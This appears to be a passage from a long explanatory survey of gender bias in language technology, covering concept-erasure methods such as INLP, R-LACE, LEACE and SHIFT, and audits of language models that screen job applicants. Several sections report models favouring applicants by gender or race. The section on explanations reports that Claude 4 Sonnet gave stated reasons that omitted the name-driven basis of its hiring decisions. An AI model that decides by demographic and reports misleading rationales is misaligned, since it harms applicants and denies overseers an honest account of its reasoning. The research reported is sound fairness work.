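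Developers nevertheless publish such scores. Van der Wal cites the documentation for Gemma 1.0, an open model that Google released in 2024. It lists CrowS-Pairs scores of 45.82 for the smaller version and 51.33 for the larger, and Winogender scores of 51.25 and 54.17. It describes the results of Google's ethics and safety evaluations as "within acceptable thresholds", but doesn't explain what the scores represent or how Google set the thresholds.

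## 2020 to 2025: erasing gender from classifier inputs with mathematical guarantees

Gonen and Goldberg showed in 2019 that a newly trained classifier could recover most of the gender information that hard debiasing was supposed to remove. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020), which they wrote with three colleagues, turned that test into a removal method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). Its goal was linear erasure, which means changing the vectors so that no linear classifier can recover gender from them. INLP was one of the five methods that Meade and colleagues later compared.

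### Iterative nullspace projection

INLP works in rounds.

1. Train a linear probe, with weights w, to predict gender from the vectors.
2. Delete the direction of w from every vector, replacing x with x − (x·w)w/‖w‖². The probe now gives every vector the same score.
3. Train a new probe on the altered vectors and go back to step 2. Stop when a new probe does no better than always guessing the more common gender.

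Step 2 is the operation Schmidt used in 2015, except that the direction comes from labelled examples instead of a pair of pronouns. Each new direction is at right angles to the earlier ones, so every round removes one more dimension from the vectors.

Suppose a dataset describes 100 women (80 nurses and 20 surgeons) and 100 men (20 nurses and 80 surgeons). Each person's vector has an occupation number (1 for a nurse, −1 for a surgeon) and a gender number (1 for a woman, −1 for a man). The first probe uses the gender number, and INLP deletes it. But occupation still predicts gender, because guessing that every nurse is a woman and every surgeon is a man is right 80% of the time. The next round therefore deletes the occupation number too, which leaves no information in the vectors.

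Ravfogel and colleagues first tried INLP on GloVe vectors. They labelled the 7,500 words that leaned furthest towards "he" and the 7,500 that leaned furthest towards "she", added 7,500 neutral words, and ran 35 rounds. Then they repeated Gonen and Goldberg's tests.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gender guessed correctly by a linear probe | 100% | 49.3% |
| Match between clusters and gender | 100% | 0.31% |
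| Correlation of bias with neighbours, professions | 0.852 | 0.734 |

The clusters that had survived hard debiasing were gone. The score for clusters is zero when they reveal nothing about gender, whereas Gonen and Goldberg's score is about 50% in that case. None of the three WEAT comparisons of men's and women's names remained significant. However, a profession's neighbours still largely matched its original bias. The researchers note that some of this is harmless, since "chemist" will always be close to other words for science, and many of those originally leaned male.

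Learning the directions from data worked much better than taking them from word pairs such as she–he and Mary–John. A linear probe identified gender correctly 54.4% of the time after ten rounds of INLP, compared with 80.7% after the researchers deleted ten word-pair directions.

For the biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues collected, the team applied INLP to the vectors that enter a classifier's last layer and then retrained that layer. They also changed the first step, training each probe on people from a single, randomly chosen occupation, because gender can be unpredictable across a whole dataset but still predictable within one occupation, such as nursing. Each gap in the table is the root mean square of the true-positive-rate gaps across occupations, in percentage points.

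| Input | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 78.2% | 80.1% | 20.3 | 12.4 |
| Averaged word vectors | 78.1% | 73.0% | 18.4 | 8.9 |
| BERT | 80.9% | 75.2% | 18.4 | 9.5 |

INLP roughly halved the gap for both averaged word vectors and BERT vectors, but lowered accuracy by more than five points. It also weakened the correlation between the gaps and the share of women in each occupation more than scrubbing did. With averaged word vectors, the correlation fell to 0.425, compared with the 0.71 that De-Arteaga and colleagues reported for text without names and pronouns. But INLP needed 300 rounds for BERT, whose vectors have only 768 dimensions, and the 300 directions it removed can hold a lot of information besides gender.

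### One direction instead of hundreds

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, looked for the smallest set of directions that would do the job. They set up a game between a probe with weights θ, which tries to predict each person's gender y, and an opponent that chooses a projection P to apply to the vectors first:

min over θ, max over P: Σ loss(y, θ·Px)

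The probe is trained to minimize the loss and the opponent to maximize it. This resembles the adversarial training of 2018, but here the opponent can only delete a fixed number of directions, which makes the game much easier to solve. The set of allowed projections is still awkward to search, so the team's algorithm, R-LACE, searches a larger set that also contains all their weighted averages, then converts the result to a true projection.

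Deleting one direction turned out to be enough. On GloVe vectors, R-LACE reduced a linear probe to guessing with a single direction, while INLP had not managed it after 20. These are the results for the biographies, using BERT without fine-tuning:

| Method | Gender guessed correctly | Occupation accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 79.1% | 14.5 |
| R-LACE, one direction | 52.5% | 78.9% | 10.9 |
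| INLP, 100 directions | 53.2% | 71.9% | 9.9 |

R-LACE hid gender from a linear probe with almost no loss of classification accuracy, though it narrowed the gap slightly less than INLP did. When the team fine-tuned BERT to recognise occupations before applying R-LACE, the probe's accuracy still fell close to chance, but the gap only narrowed from 12.3 points to 11.7.

INLP needs so many rounds because the direction that best predicts gender is usually not the best one to delete. In the example with nurses and surgeons, the average vector is (0.6, 1) for women and (−0.6, −1) for men. INLP deletes the gender number, which predicts gender perfectly, but the averages still differ in the occupation number. Deleting the direction from one average to the other, which combines both numbers, makes the averages equal in one step.

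*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) tested this simpler method on word vectors. Applying it once hid gender from linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the neighbours of randomly chosen words less. INLP produced better WEAT scores, but most of its effects appeared after linear probes had already failed. According to the paper, the extra rounds were therefore probably not removing subtler forms of bias.

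### The LEACE theorem

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved why equal averages are enough. Let X be the vectors and Z the gender labels. The following statements are equivalent:

- No linear probe predicts Z from X with a lower loss than a constant guess, which ignores X and gives everyone the same probability of being a woman.
- The average vector for women equals the average vector for men.
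- Every coordinate of X has zero covariance with Z.

The theorem covers every convex loss. A loss is convex if its value at an average of scores is never more than the average of its values at those scores. The usual training losses for linear classifiers are convex.

If women and men have the same average vector, a linear probe can't achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess. Replacing each person's score with the average score for their gender can't increase the average loss, because the loss is convex. Because the probe is linear, each group's average score is the score of its average vector, so both groups have the same average score. Giving everyone that score therefore produces an average loss no higher than the probe's.

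Conversely, if the averages differ, a probe can reduce the standard log loss by starting from the best constant guess and adding a small weight along the difference. If Z is 1 for women and 0 for men, the covariance of a coordinate with Z is the share of women multiplied by the difference between the women's average and the overall average. This covariance is zero exactly when the women's and men's averages are equal.

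Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the vectors least, measured by the average squared distance they move:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the overall average. W is the rescaling that Ono and colleagues applied to vectors before running WEAT, which makes them vary equally in every direction, and W⁺ undoes it. Between the two, P picks out the part of the rescaled vector that covaries with the attribute. When the attribute has two values, the formula reduces to

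r(x) = x − [w·(x − μ) / (w·d)] d, where w = Σ⁻¹d

The vector d is the women's average minus the men's, and Σ is the table of variances and covariances of the coordinates. The weights w define the best least-squares linear probe. LEACE uses this probe to measure how much gender a vector contains, then subtracts that amount along the line between the averages.

In the example, μ is (0, 0) and d is (1.2, 2). The table Σ has 1 on its diagonal and 0.6 elsewhere, so w is (0, 2) and w·d is 4. For a female nurse at (1, 1), w·x is 2, which is half of w·d, so LEACE subtracts half of d, or (0.6, 1), and leaves (0.4, 0).

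| Group | People | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurses | 80 | (1, 1) | (0.4, 0) |
| Male nurses | 20 | (1, −1) | (1.6, 0) |
| Female surgeons | 20 | (−1, 1) | (−1.6, 0) |
| Male surgeons | 80 | (−1, −1) | (−0.4, 0) |

The women's average is now 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 1.6 = 0, and the men's is 0.2 × 1.6 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0. Every nurse still has a positive number and every surgeon a negative one, so a classifier can tell the occupations apart, which it couldn't do after INLP.

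After LEACE edited BERT's vectors for the biographies, linear probes could predict gender no better than guessing. Accuracy at predicting occupations fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gender gap shrank from 19.8 points to 8.4. But when the researchers refitted the occupation classifier to the edited vectors, accuracy recovered to 78.1% and the gap widened again to 15.8 points. Refitting can make a classifier use the gender information that the edit leaves behind in new ways.

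### Gender beyond the averages

The example shows that a linear probe can still recover some information about gender after LEACE. Guessing that everyone with a positive number is a woman, and everyone else a man, is right for 80 of the 100 women and 80 of the 100 men. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns loss rather than accuracy. The male nurses, at 1.6, are so far on the wrong side that if a probe used the number, its large loss on them would cancel its gains on the others. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about AUC, which depends only on how a probe ranks people. With BERT's vectors the distinction mattered little, because accuracy also fell to the level of guessing.

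Nonlinear probes are a more serious problem. A small neural network still recovered the gender lean of 85.0% of words after INLP, and of more than 90% after R-LACE. Suppose the women in a dataset are split evenly between (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the men between (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both averages are (0, 0), so the vectors satisfy the theorem's condition, but a nonlinear probe can still separate the groups by multiplying the two coordinates, which gives 1 for every woman and −1 for every man.

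Some researchers have tried to remove this kind of information too. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) applies R-LACE after a nonlinear transformation of the vectors, and *Shielded Representations* (2023) replaces INLP's linear probes with neural networks. Neither approach has a guarantee as general as LEACE's. Belrose and colleagues point out that edits fitted with one kind of nonlinear transformation don't generalise well to others. They conjecture that hiding an attribute from every possible probe without damaging the vectors requires detailed knowledge of how the data arose.

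### How a second layer recovers gender

*Null It Out* argued that INLP would make a neural network's decisions fair because the last layer is linear and so can't use gender. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022), which shares two researchers with the earlier paper, points out a flaw in this argument. A classifier with several classes computes a linear score for each class and then picks the highest, and picking the highest is not linear.

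A linear classifier with four classes, whose weights are (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), puts each of the same four points in a different class. The woman at (1, 1) gets the scores 2, 0, −2 and 0, so the classifier assigns her to the first class. It assigns the other woman to the third class and the men to the second and fourth. A second linear classifier given only these labels can identify everyone's gender, although no linear probe could do so from the vectors.

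Under certain assumptions, this can't happen with only two classes. A yes-or-no decision divides the vectors with one straight cut, and a second classifier can only keep or reverse the answers, so the two together are no more powerful than one linear probe. The researchers also prove a bound like the one that follows from Feldman and colleagues' argument. If the data has equal numbers of women and men, and no linear probe guesses gender with accuracy above 50% + ε, the share of women who get a yes differs from the share of men by at most 2ε.

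The researchers tested both results on the biographies after applying R-LACE. Classifiers that chose between two occupations revealed very little about gender. But when they trained a classifier's labels specifically to reveal gender, four to eight labels were enough to recover almost all the gender information. This proves that the information is available to a two-layer network, but not that a classifier trained to recognise occupations would reveal as much, since its labels serve a different purpose.

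One response is to erase the attribute at every layer. Belrose and colleagues work from the first layer to the last because each edit changes the input to later layers. They tested this on parts of speech, such as noun and verb, instead of gender. Erasing this information from LLaMA 13B, a Meta language model, raised its prediction loss from 0.66 to 1.84 bits per byte, while deleting random directions had no effect. An older method that ignores correlations between coordinates raised the loss to 3.26. The model evidently relies on parts of speech, but the size of the increase also depends on how much other information each method removes.

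### The price of hiding gender completely

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) asks how much information can survive if no probe of any kind can recover the attribute. Let X be the original vector, A the attribute and Z the edited vector. If Z reveals nothing about A, then

I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A)

The left side is the information the edited vector retains about the original. The right side is the uncertainty about the original vector that remains once the attribute is known. Suppose there are eight equally common vectors, four that occur only for women and four only for men. Identifying one of the eight takes three bits, or two if the gender is already known, so an edit that reveals nothing about gender can retain at most two bits. It can reach that limit by pairing each woman's vector with a different man's and giving both the same output. An edit that retains 2.5 bits must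 reveal at least half a bit about gender.

Losing one bit in three can do more harm than the formula suggests, because the formula treats all information alike and a classifier may need exactly what the edit removes. Hiding gender from every probe forces every classifier that uses the vectors to satisfy demographic parity, since otherwise its decisions would reveal gender. Among the imaginary nurses and surgeons, a classifier would have to predict "nurse" for the same share of women and men. If it did so for 50% of each group, it would be wrong about at least 30 of the 100 women and 30 of the 100 men. No other share gives fewer errors in total, so perfect erasure caps accuracy here at 70%.

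Linear erasure is less strict, but it also lowers accuracy considerably when the attribute is correlated with the task label. In *Null It Out*, the researchers trained a classifier to recognise happy and sad tweets, and varied how many of the happy ones came from writers of African American English. With an even split, INLP lowered accuracy by one point and reduced the gap between the two groups of writers from 19 points to 16. When writers of African American English wrote 80% of the happy tweets, INLP reduced the gap from 45 points to 15, but accuracy fell from 84% to 67%.

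### Hidden gender and unequal errors

Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, compared methods that hide gender with methods that aim directly at equal error rates. Two of the latter are FairBatch, which changes how often the classifier sees each group during training, and Gate, which gives the classifier each person's gender and trains it on balanced data. The researchers also devised a contrastive method that mixes women's and men's vectors together. They trained a neural network to recover gender from each classifier's internal vectors. These are their results for the biographies:

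| Method | Accuracy | Gap | Gender recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 14.9 | 98.0% |
| INLP | 82.3% | 11.4 | 97.6% |
| Adversarial training | 81.9% | 9.4 | 88.6% |
| Contrastive method | 82.1% | 15.7 | 76.3% |
| FairBatch | 82.2% | 10.5 | 98.0% |
| Gate | 83.7% | 9.6 | 100% |

The contrastive method hid gender best but had the widest gap. Gate, which was not designed to hide gender, had the highest accuracy and one of the narrowest gaps.

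Shen and colleagues report a correlation of −0.222 between how well a method hid gender and how equal its error rates were, and of 0.072 in a similar experiment with tweets. These figures are less precise than they look, because the team calculated them from tens of thousands of random samples drawn from distributions fitted to five runs of each of eight methods. No method came close to hiding gender completely from the neural network, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if one did. Neither limitation affects Gate's result, which proves that a classifier can have fairly equal error rates without hiding gender at all.

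Hiding gender can even create a true-positive-rate gap between women and men in the same occupation. In the LEACE example, male and female nurses had the same occupation number before the edit, but afterwards the men are at 1.6 and the women at 0.4, much closer to the surgeons. With some random variation in the vectors, a classifier would now miss more female nurses than male ones. This can happen because LEACE equalises the averages for all women and all men, not the averages within each occupation. *Null It Out* had already addressed this problem by training each probe on a single occupation, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* likewise considers a requirement that applies within each class. It also discusses SPLINCE, which gives the same linear guarantee as LEACE but preserves the covariance between the vectors and the correct answers.

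The guarantee also depends on who is in the data. Suppose another employer uses the edited vectors for a group in which half the women and half the men are nurses. The women's average is now (0.4 − 1.6)/2 = −0.6 and the men's is 0.6, so a linear probe can detect gender again. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proves more generally that no fixed way of representing people can guarantee demographic parity for every classifier and every population.

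### Editing the features a classifier uses

All these methods need examples in which gender and the task label don't always coincide. If every nurse in the data is a woman and every professor is a man, a probe for gender is also a probe for occupation, and LEACE would delete both. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on the internal vectors of Pythia-70M, a small language model, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. They then tested it on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. It identified the correct profession for 61.9% of people, but its answers matched their gender 87.4% of the time, so it had mostly learned to tell men from women.

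Their remedy, SHIFT, relies on a person's judgement about which information is relevant. It starts with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to break each internal vector x into recognisable pieces:

x = Σ f(i) v(i) + b + ε

Each v(i) is a direction, called a feature, and f(i) measures how strongly that feature is present. Only a few of the f(i) are above zero for any one text, which tends to make the features easier to interpret than the network's individual neurons. The term b is the same for every text, and ε is the part the autoencoder does not capture.

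The researchers estimated how much the classifier's answers would change if they set each feature to zero, and found 67 that mattered. For each one, they looked at the passages that activated it most strongly and the words it made more likely. They then switched off the 55 they judged irrelevant to the profession, including features that promote words associated with women. "Worst group" in the table is the classifier's lowest accuracy among the four groups, one of which is male nurses.

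| Classifier | Profession correct | Answer matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features switched off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Switched off, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The retrained classifier did almost as well as one that had seen male nurses and female professors in training, even though it was retrained on the original biographies, in which gender predicts the profession perfectly. Refitting a classifier after LEACE had brought much of the gap back, but here retraining didn't restore the reliance on gender. The choice of features also mattered. When the team instead used the balanced data to find the 55 neurons that contributed most to predicting gender, and neutralised those, the classifier got only 75.5% of professions right.

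SHIFT changes what a classifier uses but offers no guarantee about what a new probe could find. It also depends on how well people can interpret the features, and on the autoencoder capturing everything that matters. In this experiment, the autoencoders missed between 1% and 15% of the variation in the vectors. The test was also easy in one respect, because someone who reads the passages that activate a feature can usually tell whether it represents nursing or womanhood. A feature for "women's health" in a doctor's biography would be harder to judge.

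*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) used two autoencoders, a general one and one fine-tuned to capture rarer concepts, to apply the same analysis to a biographies classifier. It also used Pythia-70M, so it doesn't show whether people could sort the features of a much larger model by hand.

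## 2023 to 2026: language models that assess job applicants

The classifiers described so far learned their task from examples with known answers. An employer can now give a language model a CV and ask whether to interview the applicant, without training it on such examples first. As Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) note in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that the software company Workday must face class-action claims over such screening. The plaintiffs allege that its algorithms discriminated against women, Black applicants and older workers.

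### A classifier made from a prompt

A language model turns its prompt into a vector h and scores every possible next word by the inner product of h with a vector for that word. The scores determine the words' probabilities. If the prompt ends with an instruction to answer yes or no, then

log [P(yes) / P(no)] = (w(yes) − w(no))·h

where w(yes) and w(no) are the vectors for the two words. A model set to give its most probable answer will answer "yes" when this number is positive. This is a linear classifier whose weights, w(yes) − w(no), come from learning to predict text, not from past hiring decisions. The prompt supplies the rest by determining h. An employer who rewords the instruction or adds a paragraph about the company therefore has a different classifier, and tests of the old one may not apply to it.

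Developers also train these models on people's ratings of their answers, partly to prevent offensive statements, so direct questions about stereotypes reveal little. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on BBQ, a set of questions about which of two people fits a stereotype. For 98% of the questions where the text gave no evidence either way, GPT-4 correctly answered that it lacked the information. But a model can learn to handle questions that are obviously about prejudice without learning to ignore the name on a CV, because the two kinds of prompt produce different vectors h.

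### Sorting words between Julia and Ben

WEAT needs a model's vectors, which companies often keep private. Bai and colleagues therefore adapted the Implicit Association Test so that it needs only answers. Their prompt lists words such as "wedding" and "office" in random order and tells the model to write one of two names, for instance Julia or Ben, after each. The score is

bias = N(Julia, home)/N(Julia) + N(Ben, career)/N(Ben) − 1

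where N(Julia) is the number of words paired with Julia and N(Julia, home) is how many of those concern home and family. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no association. In one test with school subjects, GPT-4 gave "girl" five humanities and two sciences, and "boy" the reverse, which scores 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43.

The paper's printed formula doesn't match its worked example. In the example, Julia gets three of seven wedding words and Ben gets six of seven office words. The paper divides by the length of each word list and gives the score as 3/7 + 6/7 − 1 = 0.29. The printed formula divides by the number of words each name received, which would give 3/4 + 6/10 − 1 = 0.35. A follow-up, *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), divides by the length of each word list.

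Bai and colleagues ran 33,600 prompts on eight models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and three sizes of Llama 2. On average, the models showed the expected association for 19 of 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. They tended to pair women with home, the humanities and powerlessness, and larger models tended to have higher bias scores. These scores show that the models have learned the stereotypes, which is not quite the same as being prejudiced. The prompt gives two names and two contrasting sets of words, so the stereotype is the obvious way to match them. The researchers say they don't necessarily want a model that scores zero, since it might be unable to recognise a stereotype.

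The researchers therefore also tested GPT-4's decisions. GPT-4 wrote short profiles of Julia and Ben, a young married couple, and then suggested which workshop each should lead. It tended to choose Julia for the one on weddings and Ben for the one on management. The stereotypes were much weaker when the researchers asked about one person at a time. GPT-4 agreed 91% of the time that a female student should study science, and 100% of the time that she should study the humanities.

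The association score also predicted GPT-4's decisions. The odds of a stereotyped decision were 2.68 times as high at a score of 1 as at 0, equivalent to a rise in probability from 50% to 73%. A WEAT-style score predicted the decisions less well, but it was at a disadvantage because its vectors came from a different OpenAI model. GPT-4 also did both tasks in one prompt, so its word list was already part of the text when it made the decision. A model that simply continued the pattern would produce the same correlation, so the result may not be progress on the old problem of intrinsic scores that don't predict behaviour. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the final version of the study in 2025.

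### Audits with identical CVs

Hiring audits are closer to what an employer does. They copy an experiment by the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan, who answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious CVs. CVs with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. When two CVs differ only in the name, any consistent difference in the response must be due to the name.

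Gao and colleagues tested 13 models for gender bias in this way. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and invented candidates with matching schools and previous employers. Each candidate appeared under a man's name and a woman's name, from lists of distinctively Black and White names. They prompted each model to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no. Each model judged 48,048 pairs. The gap in the table is the women's callback rate minus the men's, in percentage points.

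| Model | Callback rate | Gap | Pairs where only the woman got a yes | Pairs where only the man did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | −1.92 | 827 | 1,750 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | 5.80 | 3,926 | 1,137 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57% | 1.85 | 1,484 | 597 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 46% | 2.12 | 3,008 | 1,991 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | 0.63 | 1,502 | 1,200 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% | 0.03 | 1,886 | 1,873 |
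| GPT-5.4-mini | 81% | −0.11 | 1,684 | 1,738 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, was the only model that significantly favoured men. Of the 12 later models, ten significantly favoured women and two had no significant gap. The gaps are mostly small, but Claude 3 Haiku's gap of 5.8 percentage points was large relative to its low acceptance rates: about 28% for women and 22% for men. The men's rate was about 79% of the women's, just below the 80% threshold in the American rule of thumb.

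Names can affect decisions even when the average gap is near zero. With GPT-5.4-mini, changing the name changed the decision in 3,422 pairs (7%), but the changes went both ways and cancelled out. Some of these changes may come from individual names rather than gender, which is not much better for a rejected applicant.

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to prevent discrimination first reversed the bias and then reduced it. The trend is consistent with this explanation, but they had only one model from 2023 and didn't compare any model before and after such efforts. Progress isn't uniform in other tasks either. In *When LLMs Imagine People*, Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026) had 12 models invent user profiles and found that newer models didn't consistently show a weaker link between traits such as gender and a profile's occupation and class.

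Most other audits also found that recent models favour women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study of Japanese hiring, reports that Rozado found this bias in nearly all of 22 models across 70 professions. But *FAIRE* (2025) found small differences in CV scores that favoured men in some fields and women in others.

### More qualified, but paid less

Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, studied pay as well as hiring. They used 120 real, anonymous CVs from 24 fields and the 25 most popular names for each gender. In a second experiment, they used gender-neutral names followed by "she/her", "he/him" or "they/them". In three separate prompts, they asked the models how qualified the person was on a scale from 1 to 10, whether to hire them, and what total pay to offer. The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0, Mistral 7B and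 versions of Llama 2. The paper was published in April 2026 but is based on a 2024 thesis, so all the models were old by then.

Most of the models rated women as more qualified. Overall, women were 14% more likely to be hired than men with the same CV. Yet every model except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less money on average. The widest gap was for consultants in one version of the Mistral test, where the model offered women 89 cents for every dollar it offered men. Averaged over all fields, the gap was under 3 cents. Auditors who tested only hiring would have concluded that these models favoured women.

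The team tried asking the models to explain their answers and, separately, telling them to uphold the company's values of diversity, equity and inclusion by judging everyone fairly. Neither change to the prompt reduced bias consistently. Asking for explanations also made the models between 15% and 40% less likely to hire anyone.

The diversity instruction may have widened some gaps. For GPT-3.5 with gendered names, the p-value for the difference in hiring fell from 0.012 to about 3 × 10⁻²¹ with the instruction. The number of queries was the same, so the difference was probably much larger. A reminder about diversity might lead a model to favour women, although the prompt also asks for fairness.

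The study's bias score is 1 minus the p-value, which, as with WEAT, is a poor measure of the size of a gap. The score therefore rose only from 0.988 to 1.000 despite this change. A prompt that halved a very large gap could likewise leave the score at almost exactly 1 and be counted as a failure.

### Why the direction differs

The models Bai and colleagues tested gave women the stereotyped role, whereas most hiring audits find a preference for women. The same model can do both. Suppose a model gives Julia a score of 0.5 for the wedding workshop and 0.1 for the management workshop, and gives Ben 0 for both. An audit that tests one job at a time will find that the model favors Julia for both. But if each person must lead one workshop, giving Julia the weddings and Ben the management totals 0.5, while the reverse totals 0.1. A general preference for women adds the same amount to both arrangements,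 so only the stereotype affects the choice.

The wording of a job advertisement can also matter. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* cites a study in which advertisements in male-dominated fields stressed leadership and technical expertise, and ChatGPT repeated this emphasis when it assessed candidates. Audits of the same model can disagree. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* cites two CV audits of the same version of GPT-3.5, one of which found extensive gender bias and the other none.

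In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) rewrote existing bias tests in two forms to isolate the effect of comparison. The first form is a question about a single person ("Should the school hire Mary?"), and the second is a forced choice between two people ("Who should be hired, Mary or James?"). Their measure, the parity gap, is the average probability of favouring one group minus that of favouring the other. In scenarios where someone stands to gain, Llama 3.1 70B had a gap of about zero in single questions and 0.77 towards women in forced choices, which means it picked the woman about 88% of the time when it had to choose.

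The direction of the bias depended on the content. Models favoured women when they assigned advantages, attributed toxic statements to men, and chose stereotyped answers in the BBQ benchmark. Offering a neutral option reduced the number of biased choices, but the remaining choices were still skewed. When the text contained enough information to settle the question, results from forced choices and single questions no longer differed significantly.

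Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found much less bias in a more realistic comparison. They had five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, assess applicants for hiring, lending and medical triage by rating them, accepting or rejecting them, and ranking them in groups of four. After correction for multiple testing, none of the 36 planned comparisons was significant, including the nine between women and men. These results came from the rankings, where the models could declare a tie and the applicants differed in quality, so names had less influence.

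Vohra and Ravikiran's test was too small to refute the small gaps in Gao and colleagues' audit. Both teams tested Qwen3.5-397B, but Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model only 12 CVs, each under 40 names. Half the names were women's, so each model assessed 240 applications from women, and a gap of 0.63 percentage points would change only one or two of those decisions.

Some of their most useful results concern the audits. The models gave tied ranks to every set of four CVs that differed only in the applicant's name, and usually described the task as a test of fairness when asked about its purpose. They did the same when the CVs differed only in a hobby, so a tie doesn't show that a model ignores race or gender. Being listed first raised an applicant's rank by about as much as the largest demographic effect, or more.

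In a side experiment on rewording the prompt, applicants with Black names appeared to get lower ratings. The researchers found that their program had paired those names with weaker CVs, and the effect disappeared when they corrected the error.

### What the top answer leaves out

Many audits record only whether the model answered yes or no. *When the Top Answer Decides* (Havinga, 2026) compared such answers with their underlying probabilities in six decision models, which are language models built to choose among fixed options for other software. The main test varied a person's gender, age and race across 70 kinds of decision about them, such as whether to grant a loan or a visa.

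Five of the six models gave women a significantly higher probability of the favourable answer, but by at most 1.5 percentage points on average. Changing the applicant from a man to a woman altered the top answer in only 1% to 3.5% of cases. If a model gives a woman a probability of 0.82 and a man 0.80, both get a yes, and an audit that compares only the answers finds no difference. The difference in probability would still matter to an employer who interviews only the highest-scoring applicants.

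Top answers can also exaggerate a model's preference. When a model called clef-flash had to guess whether a girl or a boy wrote a phrase that gave no clue to gender, its average probability for "girl" rather than "boy" was 0.59. Yet "girl" made up 89% of its top answers that named either. If the probability had been exactly 0.59 for every phrase, the share would have been 100%. Coreference systems did something similar in 2018, when they never identified a manager as a woman.

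Developers of these models advise acting only on confident answers, but the answers that remain can be more stereotyped. On BBQ questions without enough evidence for an answer, an IBM model named a person 347 times, and 76% of those answers fitted the stereotype. Discarding the less confident answers left 212, of which 85% fitted it, because the filter removed about a third of the stereotyped answers and 60% of the others. The filter still prevented many unfounded answers, so whether it helps depends on whether one cares more about how many there are or what share of them fit the stereotype.

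### Anti-bias prompts in realistic settings

Earlier studies had found that an instruction not to discriminate could almost eliminate bias in simple tests. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, confirmed this and then made the tests more like real hiring. They used about 110 real CVs from information technology workers and four anti-bias instructions, which ranged from a short reminder of the law to several paragraphs on fairness. They then added a company's name and location, and text about its culture from its careers page. In some tests, they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

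With these additions, the same instructions no longer worked reliably. Differences in interview rates reached 12 percentage points and consistently favoured women over men and Black over White applicants, though the gender gaps were generally smaller than the racial ones. The researchers suspected that the language about diversity on Meta's careers page caused the bias, but removing it made little difference, and they don't know what the cause was. Vohra and Ravikiran kept their prompts minimal, so their null results don't show whether newer models would pass this test.

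Asking the model for an explanation before it decided removed the gaps in some tests, but the gaps returned when the employer was selective. Other evidence on reasoning is also mixed. Marcuzzi and colleagues found that reasoning made forced choices more biased, while *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* reports that it reduces some biased associations.

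A model's explanations are also a poor way to detect its bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision depended on the applicant's race or gender, and none of its explanations mentioned either. In one example, the model accepted "Tamika Williams", and its stated reasons were 20 years of experience and leadership. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same CV, and its stated reasons included an outdated format and too much military and government work.

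### Gender directions inside a language model

Karvonen and Marks then turned to a method much like the one from 2016. They ran an open model on artificial texts about women and men and averaged its internal vectors for each group. The difference between the averages, with each coordinate divided by its standard deviation and the result scaled to length 1, gave a gender direction u for each layer. Whenever the model read a CV, they replaced every vector v with

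v − (v·u − b)u

where b is the midpoint between the two groups' average projections onto u. They did the same for race.

Hard debiasing sets a word's projection to zero, whereas this edit sets it to b. If women's texts average 5 along u and men's average 3, the edit sets every vector's projection to 4. Zero would be far outside the model's normal range, which may be why setting the projection to zero badly damaged the Gemma-3 models. The method needs no list of neutral words because it edits every word, including "she" and "he", as Prost and colleagues did in their strongest variant for occupation classifiers.

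The edit reduced the gaps in interview rates to under 1 percentage point in most tests and under 2.5 in all of them. The directions came from artificial texts but also worked on real CVs, which is good evidence that the method generalises. The table shows the edit's side effects. MMLU is a general knowledge exam, and the interview rates come from tests with realistic context.

| Model | Change in MMLU score, in points | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
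|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | −0.10 | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | −0.48 | 79.6% | 79.3% |
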